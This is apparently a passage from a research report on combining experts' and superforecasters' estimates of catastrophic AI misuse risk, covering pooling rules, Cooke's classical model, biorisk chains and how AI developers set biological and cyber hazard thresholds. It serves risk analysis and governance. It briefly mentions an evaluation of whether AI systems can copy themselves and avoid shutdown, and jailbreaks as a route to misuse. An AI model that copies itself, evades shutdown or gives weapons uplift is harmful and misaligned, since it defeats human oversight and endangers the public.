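The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, but the arguments may explain little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Adversarial collaborations do sometimes change beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and the rest gave more complicated answers.

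Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

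Timing mattered more. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries longer to become the dominant force in the world. When asked about the next 1,000 years, the groups gave fairly close estimates. That question also covered less extreme outcomes, such as a large fall in human well-being, so the longer period isn't the only reason they agreed.

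Many sceptics thought that a long series of things would have to go wrong before AI could kill everyone, while concerned participants thought that a long series of things would have to go right for humanity to survive. These approaches can lead to very different estimates, even when the probability assigned to each step seems reasonable. If extinction requires five failures in a row and each has a 30% chance, the risk is about 0.2%. If survival requires five successes in a row and each has a 90% chance, the risk is about 41%.

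Both groups used history to support their views. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. They disagreed about which part of the past resembles the future, and knowing more about AI doesn't settle that. The groups also trusted different people. The sceptics would have learned a lot from seeing superforecasters change their minds, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing from a similar change among leading AI safety researchers.

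One sceptic thought vivid scenarios were part of the problem, and complained that the concerned group had a "far easier time envisioning" catastrophes than harmless outcomes. The organisers also noticed possible personality differences. For example, the sceptics were more likely to finish tasks on time, which might suggest greater conscientiousness.

Since the organisers chose people for their extreme disagreement, the project can't show how much a typical expert differs from a typical superforecaster. It also covered existential risk from AI in general, and misuse is only one possible cause. People forecasting misuse can draw on past outbreaks, terrorist plots and cybercrime, so they should find it easier to choose a base rate than people forecasting the arrival of a more intelligent species. That may be one reason experts and superforecasters roughly agreed about moderately large epidemics.

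Researchers could test how much the method of reasoning matters by randomly assigning half the specialists and half the superforecasters in a study to start from a base rate, and the rest to work through the steps of an attack. The questions should be about events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as next year's ransomware losses. If specialists and superforecasters who use the same method give similar answers, much of the usual gap between them comes from how they reason rather than what they know.

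## How can insiders' and outsiders' estimates be combined?

In the 2022 tournament, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is about 0.5%, and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Giving more weight to people who do well on test questions often beats a plain average, but nobody seems to have written a good set of test questions for AI misuse. It may be more useful to split the problem into steps and ask each group about the steps it knows, which also shows what the groups disagree about.

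### Why the averaging rule matters

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, which adds up the probabilities and divides by how many there are:

*arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n*

For 1% and 0.01% this gives 0.505%, almost exactly half the higher estimate. The lower estimate hardly matters.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99 and a 0.01% chance means odds of 1 to 9,999.

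*odds = p ÷ (1 − p)*

*combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)*

*combined probability = combined odds ÷ (1 + combined odds)*

The two estimates combine to odds of about 1 to 995, or 0.1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that combining them this way is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The middle is therefore measured by ratios rather than differences, so 0.1% is in the middle because it is a tenth of one estimate and ten times the other.

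With this rule, a very low estimate can dominate the result in the way that a high one dominates the arithmetic mean.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% and 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 1% and 0 | 0.5% | 0 |

The last row is a problem in practice because six superforecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are. An analyst would have to replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of number would affect the result.

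The median of two people's estimates is halfway between them, the same as their arithmetic mean. In larger groups, the median depends on how many insiders and outsiders took part. If all 73 superforecasters in the tournament's final survey on engineered pathogens had said 0.01% and all seven biorisk experts 1%, the median of all 80 answers would be 0.01%, and the experts' answers would have had no effect on it. To give the two groups equal weight, an analyst has to summarise each one first and then combine the summaries.

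Which average is right depends on why the estimates differ. Suppose one mechanic says that a car's brakes have a 50% chance of failing today, and another says one in a trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is one in a million, but nobody who takes the first mechanic seriously should drive the car. If one mechanic is right and there is no way to tell which, the chance of failure is the arithmetic mean, about 25%. The geometric mean suits cases where people have much the same evidence and each makes some error in turning it into a number. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that it is exactly right when, for example, both reports repeat the same evidence.

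The choice of averaging rule matters less when the estimates are closer. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds is 3.2%, a difference that few decisions would depend on. Disagreements about the worst biological disasters are much larger, so the rule can matter more there than another year of research.

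Some forecasting researchers go further and multiply the average log-odds by a number above one, which pushes the result away from 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites studies in which this "extremizing" improved scores in forecasting tournaments. It makes sense when several people have each found separate evidence for the same conclusion. For rare events, it can push the estimate far too low. With a multiplier of 1.5, the combined estimate from 1% and 0.01% falls to about 0.003%, which is lower than either person's. Both people may have given low numbers simply because such events are rare, in which case extremizing treats one shared reason as two separate pieces of evidence.

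Specialists and generalists usually have partly different evidence, so neither average fits the situation perfectly. If the result will go into a calculation of expected deaths, the arithmetic mean is the safer default, because a 50% chance that the specialist's 1% estimate is right implies a risk of about 0.5%. But an analyst should report both averages, since a reader who sees only "0.1%" can't tell that another reasonable rule gives five times as much.

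### Best guesses and ranges

Averaging is riskier for quantities such as the number of attackers. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts seem to have very fat tails, so enormous errors are far more common than on a bell curve. Using simulated data, he showed that averages of such forecasts may never converge, however many people contribute.

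Asking for ranges helps, but they are easy to combine wrongly. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. It is better to work out how probable each expert thinks every value is, then average those probabilities. The combined range then runs from about 0 to 11, which shows that the experts disagree.

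The mistake can also make a best guess less accurate. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of their best guesses was 533, while the middle of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that errors from averaging best guesses were typically 1.46 times as large as errors from combining distributions with equal weights.

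### Cooke's classical model

Weighting everyone's estimates equally wastes information if some people are much better judges than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which sets the weights by testing people. Calleo (2026) describes how it works in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

The analyst first writes test questions from the experts' field, often about ten. The analyst knows the answers or will soon know them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

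The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those shares. The analyst calculates

*T = 2N × sum of [s × ln(s ÷ p)]*

where N is the number of test questions, p is the expected share in each bin, s is the actual share, and a bin with no answers adds nothing. The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck, which the analyst reads from a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

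A person could be well calibrated but useless by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst sets a common scale for each question, from the lowest number anyone gave to the highest, with the true answer included and a margin of 10% at each end. Then

*information = sum of [p × ln(p ÷ r)]*

where r is the share of the scale that each bin covers. The score is the average over all the questions, and narrower ranges raise it. Finally,

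*weight = calibration × information, if calibration reaches the cut-off; otherwise 0*

and the analyst rescales the weights so that they add up to one. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. The weights then go into an arithmetic mean:

*weighted mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

Here is how this might work for the superforecaster who says 0.01% and the specialist who says 1%. The test results are invented.

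| | Superforecaster | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Typical 90% range on a scale from 0 to 100 | 20 to 80 | 40 to 60 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.155 | 0.116 |
| Weight | 57% | 43% |

The specialist's ranges missed four of the ten answers when they should have missed about one, but the ranges were much narrower, so the specialist still gets 43% of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.43%. If the cut-off were 0.2, the specialist would be excluded and the estimate would fall to 0.01%. The cut-off can therefore matter more than any of the averaging rules.

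### Does weighting by performance work?

In early results, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison measured success by the method's own score, on the same questions that had been used to set the weights. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set them.

The first such tests gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

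Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is unfair to his method. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. If the coin has landed heads and tails equally often, the two experts deserve equal weight. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance, and the test then scores that forecast against the removed tail. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way.

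Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be less than one in five million.

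Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information. Their calibration on new questions was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54), but their ranges were much narrower, which gave them the higher combined score. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a catastrophe might reasonably prefer equal weights. But performance weights also did better by a measure that doesn't depend on Cooke's score. In an earlier analysis of 75 million out-of-sample predictions, the middle of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than that of the equal-weighted forecast 74% of the time.

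People seem to differ in skill, not just luck. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the differences between the best and worst members were far smaller than in the real panels. Good calibration is also rare, which makes it worth looking for. Calleo found that three-quarters of 453 experts in 45 published studies had calibration scores below 0.05. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, fewer than a third of the individuals in 33 later studies were statistically accurate.

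The strongest objection is that virologists won't answer enough questions to show who is well calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten questions are too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

Test questions may also not be independent. Calleo reanalysed a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge in attacks would make every expert wrong on most of these eight through a single mistake. He estimated that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. All 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the method gave one of them 98% of the weight. Correcting for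 the overlap still left that person with about 85%, so the final forecast was essentially one poorly calibrated expert's opinion.

In Calleo's simulations, weights without a cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the cut-off, almost all the weight went to one or two people, and the gain shrank to at most 6% and sometimes disappeared. Simulated experts may not behave like real ones, but the evidence seems stronger for giving good judges more weight than for excluding everyone else.

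### Test questions for AI misuse

There are no past AI-assisted epidemics to use as test questions, but each link in the chain from intent to harm has smaller questions with answers, and a set could include some from each:

| Link | Possible test question |
|---|---|
| Do people try? | How many people did a country's courts convict last year of seeking a biological weapon? |
| Does it work? | In a finished but unpublished trial, what share of novices grew healthy cells without AI? |
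| Does anyone stop them? | If inspectors place 100 harmless but suspicious orders for DNA, how many will suppliers refuse? |
| How much harm? | How many people caught a given disease before health officials noticed the outbreak? |
| How capable is the AI? | What will the next leading model score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting? |

Cybersecurity offers far more material, including the FBI's yearly loss figures. Expert elicitation isn't new there either. *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012) applied it to the risks a business faces.

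Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest that short-run questions used as proxies for a distant risk should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another. Weak correlation between questions guards against the problem in the political violence study. Ten questions about a single laboratory trial would not meet this requirement, since anyone who overestimates novices will get most of them wrong. The researchers also want to exclude questions that would help people with bad intentions, which rules out many of the most relevant ones in virology.

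When no short-run question is suitable, they propose reciprocal scoring, the method used in the 2022 tournament for distant dates. They recommend treating these scores with caution, as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes.

Even with good test questions, weighting people by their accuracy might not change the combined estimate much. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of catastrophic risk, so these weights would hardly have mattered. Someone who is good at judging novices' cell cultures may also know nothing about terrorists, so it would be better to weight each person separately for each link than to give them one weight for everything.

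### Splitting the problem

If people are good at judging different links, they don't all need to estimate the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a virologist puts the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic at 1%, a superforecaster puts it at 0.01%, and both explain how they reached their estimates.

| Link | Virologist | Superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 |
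| Chance that an attempt works in the laboratory | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Chance that nobody stops it and an epidemic follows | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Yearly risk | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

The two people nearly agree about the biology, and their totals differ a hundredfold mostly because they disagree about the number of attempts, which is outside the virologist's field. If the superforecaster estimates the attempts from past cases and the virologist estimates the other two links, the combined estimate is 0.02 × 10% × 20% = 0.04%. This is lower than either average of the totals, because both averages include the virologist's guess about the number of attempts. If a terrorism researcher then showed that there are 0.3 serious attempts a year, the estimate would rise to 0.6%.

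Arithmetic averaging gives different answers depending on whether the analyst averages before or after multiplying the links. The arithmetic means of the three rows are 0.26, 7.5% and 15%, which multiply to 0.29%, while the arithmetic mean of the two totals is 0.505%. Geometric means give about 0.1% either way, which is one argument for using them inside a chain.

A bigger problem is that the links depend on one another. An AI system that gives good laboratory advice is probably also good at helping people avoid detection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be good at both, making the last two probabilities 18% and 36%, and a 50% chance that it will be good at neither, making them 2% and 4%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, which multiply to 2%. But the average of the two products is 3.3%, so the yearly risk is 0.066%, not 0.04%. Jackson and colleagues report that most current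 models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. But modelling the connections soon becomes unmanageable, since five factors have ten pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a practical advantage in short chains.

Participants in their workshop also warned that detailed models can seem more accurate than they are, and that a model of a few scenarios may give only a lower bound on total risk. They favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models might produce different estimates of expected damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which is enough for some decisions.

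### Righetti's chain

Righetti's 2025 model of epidemics started by lone attackers illustrates why splitting an estimate is useful. He divided potential attackers into three groups by education and estimated most of the links separately for each group. Arrows in the table show how his estimates change if AI passes his tests for laboratory help and planning help. The last row is the product of his central estimates.

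| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would succeed in a good laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed in the real world | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
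| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The totals are about 0.16% and 1.1%. Righetti's own figures are slightly lower, at 0.15% and 1.05%, because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each factor from a range instead of using one central value. His 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% before the AI improvement and from 0.15% to 13% after it. He multiplied by a sixth factor, an average of about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, to get expected deaths.

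People with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI help, but science and engineering graduates account for about 60% of it with AI help, which changes which expert is most useful. A virologist can judge how often her trained colleagues would succeed, but the graduates' share depends on how much AI helps them, and a laboratory trial can measure that better than any expert can guess it.

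Part of the increase comes from an assumption about motivation rather than laboratory work. Righetti assumed that graduates and other people would be twice as willing to try if they knew that AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, his central estimates give about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Terrorism researchers could judge whether the assumption is plausible, which no test of an AI model will show.

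When Righetti had the model reviewed, he asked all six experts and five superforecasters to estimate every factor, rather than assigning the links to different specialists. This took about five hours. They then saw what their answers implied and gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. Afterwards they read a summary of everyone's reasons and could revise their estimates. With AI help, the combined median rose from 0.1% a year (90% range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000.

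The experts expected AI to create fewer capable attackers than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number of people able to make a known virus rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000. In both groups of reviewers, the range of uncertainty widened at each step, from about a factor of 10 for the number of people to a factor of 100 for epidemic risk and 1,000 for deaths.

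The true uncertainty is probably larger still. Righetti combined the reviewers' ranges by taking the medians of their low ends and of their high ends. This has the same weakness as averaging the ends of ranges, especially when some of the ranges don't overlap. Combining the reviewers' whole distributions would probably have produced a wider range than 0.1% to 3.3%. The close match between their medians and his is also only weak support for his estimate, since they had read his draft.

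Dividing the work differently would make better use of each person. Terrorism researchers and superforecasters could estimate how many people would attempt an attack, virologists how often trained people succeed, and police and DNA suppliers how many attackers would be stopped. Each group would still have to know what the previous group assumed. The estimates would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

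### AI systems as a third forecaster

AI systems can now add their own estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. In mid-2026, the institute's post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts, which another model combines into a final number.

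ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. On an early ranking for these, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters. Its other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events that require more judgment. Cassi's system was also slightly ahead of the superforecasters on those, the first publicly named system to achieve this. However, the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every year. The Institute considers the results better evidence that AI has matched the superforecasters than that it has surpassed them.

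For ordinary questions, such as next year's losses from cybercrime, an AI system is now a reasonable third opinion. For rare catastrophes, forecasting scores provide almost no evidence of whether its estimates are accurate. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets 0.0001 and one who said 0.01% gets practically zero. For an event that does happen, the scores for saying 60% and 70% differ by 0.07, which is 700 times as much. An AI system could therefore rank first while being wrong by a factor of 100 about every rare event.

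AI forecasts are also not independent of human ones, because the models learn from what specialists and forecasters have published. Suppose an AI system gives 0.03% in the original example. The median of 1%, 0.03% and 0.01% is the AI's answer, the geometric mean of the odds is 0.07%, and the arithmetic mean is 0.35%. If the AI reached 0.03% by reading the same tournament reports as everyone else, the analyst has counted some of the evidence twice, and the median is an estimate based on that repeated evidence.

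Adding AI systems doesn't necessarily help, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Test questions can identify the unreliable models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to groups of language models and found it most useful when some of the models were unreliable. When all the models were strong, simple averages did about as well.

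Language models may be more useful for analyzing individual links in the chain than for providing another estimate of the total. An analyst could use them to find the links where small changes most affect the total, then focus the human experts' limited time on those. The analyst would still have to check samples of the models' answers, because Claude's ransomware estimates differed so much from the security experts'.

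## Whose judgments go into AI developers' hazard thresholds today?

Biologists and security researchers supply much of the evidence that AI developers use to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. But the developers' own staff choose the hazard thresholds, interpret the evidence and make the decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published a rule for combining specialists' estimates, such as taking the median or using Cooke's weights. Outsiders can usually learn what a company decided, but not how much its experts disagreed.

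### What do the thresholds measure?

METR proposed written safety policies for AI developers in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the strongest public models, rely on the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), respectively. The table paraphrases these policies' thresholds for biological and cyber misuse.

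| Developer and hazard | The model reaches the threshold if it... | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Uplift |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Uplift |
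| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "High" | gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Uplift |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "Critical" | enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without people | Uplift or capability |
| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
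| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, biology and similar weapons | helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Estimated harm |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Estimated harm |

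Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The company reserves it for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's survival, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind has the widest list of the three. Google DeepMind also counts harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis.

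Each kind of threshold needs different expertise. A security researcher can check whether a model has broken into a browser. Judging whether a model enables novices to make a virus also requires knowing what novices can do, which virologists badly overestimated in the 2025 laboratory trial. Google DeepMind's thresholds are the hardest to judge because they concern expected harm, which depends on every step from intent to harm.

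Uplift also depends on what the developer compares the model with. OpenAI compares the model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 12% with last year's AI and 13% with a new model. The new model adds eight percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only one compared with last year's AI, which people already have.

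A fixed baseline prevents a company from calling each new model harmless because it is only slightly better than the last one. But the baseline gets harder to measure each year, because researchers can no longer easily find novices who have never used a chatbot. Someone has to estimate how such people would have performed.

The wording also leaves a lot to the judgment of the people who apply it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Righetti assumed that about 20 million science and engineering graduates have enough money to attempt an attack, so in that group the threshold could mean enabling 2,000 people or all 20 million. The post also calls the High cyber threshold vague and points out that AI could make human hackers far more effective before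 it automates their work.

### Where do domain experts come in?

Domain experts have the most influence in the middle of the process, when developers test a model. Company insiders have more at the beginning and the end.

| Step | Who does it | Where their expertise lies |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Company staff, with some outside advice | AI and the hazard's field |
| Setting the threshold | Company staff, executives and boards | AI and management |
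| Writing tests | Company staff and outside groups such as SecureBio | The hazard's field and AI |
| Supplying the expert score | Practitioners who take the test | The hazard's field |
| Probing the model by hand | Specialists from inside and outside the company | The hazard's field and AI |
| Interpreting mixed results | Internal experts and committees | AI, with some from the hazard's field |
| Signing off | Executives or an internal governance body | Management and AI |

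At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the thresholds. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its policy page. Anthropic did not name the critics of the old wording or describe what they disagreed about.

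The revised threshold depends on the judgment that scarce expertise is the main barrier to developing new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but lacks a top specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Someone who thinks the main barrier is getting materials, or being willing to use such a weapon, would watch for something else.

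Practitioners influence hazard thresholds more directly when their own test results become the standard for judging a model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a model can beat a typical virologist but not the best team, so the conclusion can depend on the choice of comparison. The virologists who take such a test don't decide which score should count as dangerous.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful that help is. A virologist may spot a subtle mistake that an automated test would miss, or a helpful hint that no one had thought to test for. But she also knows which questions to ask and which answers to ignore. Because of the curse of knowledge, she may overestimate how much the model would help a beginner.

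OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for using outside testers, including to confirm the company's claims and catch its blind spots. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named five organisations that had tested its o3 model: the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early versions of the model as well as release candidates. METR and Apollo mainly study AI systems, and Pattern Labs specialises in security. The government institutes can draw on biosecurity specialists, but none of the five is a virology laboratory.

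The o3 model also shows how much a hazard rating depends on interpretation. OpenAI said in o3's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, that its internal Safety Advisory Group had placed o3 below the High threshold for biology. At about the same time, o3 matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the result that experts had associated with a fivefold rise in epidemic risk.

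Both judgments could be reasonable, because a written test leaves out the laboratory work. Soon afterwards, OpenAI wrote that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level, and that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier but not an absolute one. The committee had to decide how much weight to give that barrier, and OpenAI did not publish the committee members' individual estimates.

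The people who make the final decision are even further removed from laboratory work. Anthropic's internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. The board and the trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

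At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that identify risks, analyse the model's capabilities and explicitly determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment, on which virologists have no special authority.

It can be hard to tell who does this work even within one company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

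### Stronger biological safeguards without proof

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-known case of a company applying stronger biological safeguards because it couldn't rule out a danger. Anthropic had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold, which was significant help for people with basic technical training. Today's threshold for known weapons is almost the same.

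Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if it could make a positive case that the model was far enough from a threshold, a requirement it had set itself in October 2024. Otherwise, it had to apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, even without proof that the model was dangerous, and check that the model did not need even more protection. When experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous, a rule like this favours the more worried ones, because their doubts can be enough to defeat the case for safety.

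One important piece of evidence was a small trial in which people without weapons expertise wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, the average score was 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Claude Opus 4, about 2.5 times as high. Using simple quantitative models, the company had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but close enough that a slightly different group of participants could have raised it above that limit.

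The threshold was about uplift, but these two cut-offs came from estimates of risk, which also depend on steps leading to harm that biologists may know little about.

Outside specialists, including SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte, worked with Anthropic on the biological evaluations, and biosecurity experts red-teamed the model. Anthropic combined their findings with its own and made the decision itself. It did not publish each expert's estimate of whether the model had crossed the threshold, so outsiders cannot calculate a median or weighted average.

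Critics objected more to a preceding rule change than to the decision itself. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, complained that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

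Anthropic explains in the policy's list of changes that the biological danger it had in mind required many people to use an unprotected model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft. It also thought too few employees could steal the weights for this to matter much. The argument is plausible, but a single thief could publish the weights for everyone. Judging how likely that is requires knowledge of espionage and staff security, not virology.

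Later evidence doesn't clearly show whether the safeguards were necessary. The laboratory trial that started the following month found no overall benefit from AI for novices, but it was too small to exclude a modest one. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

### A cyber threshold that OpenAI decided it had crossed

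On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It based this on early test results "in addition to expert assessments". OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and planned further tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

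By 1 September it had stopped hedging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the threshold, and describes three kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than the company's previous model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
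- In assessments led by experts, Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected browser. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This evidence is much firmer than the evidence for biology. An attack on a browser either works or fails, and OpenAI can safely try it on its own machines, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent test with a dangerous virus.

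The decision still required judgment, because the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the results OpenAI described concern browser software and one operating system. A security expert has to judge whether a model that can break into these could also break into hospital networks or power stations.

OpenAI did not name the experts, say how many there were or disclose whether they worked for the company. It also did not report whether any of them thought Astra fell short of the threshold. Readers therefore cannot tell whether, for example, nine in ten experts agreed or only six in ten, which might affect how they treat the conclusion.

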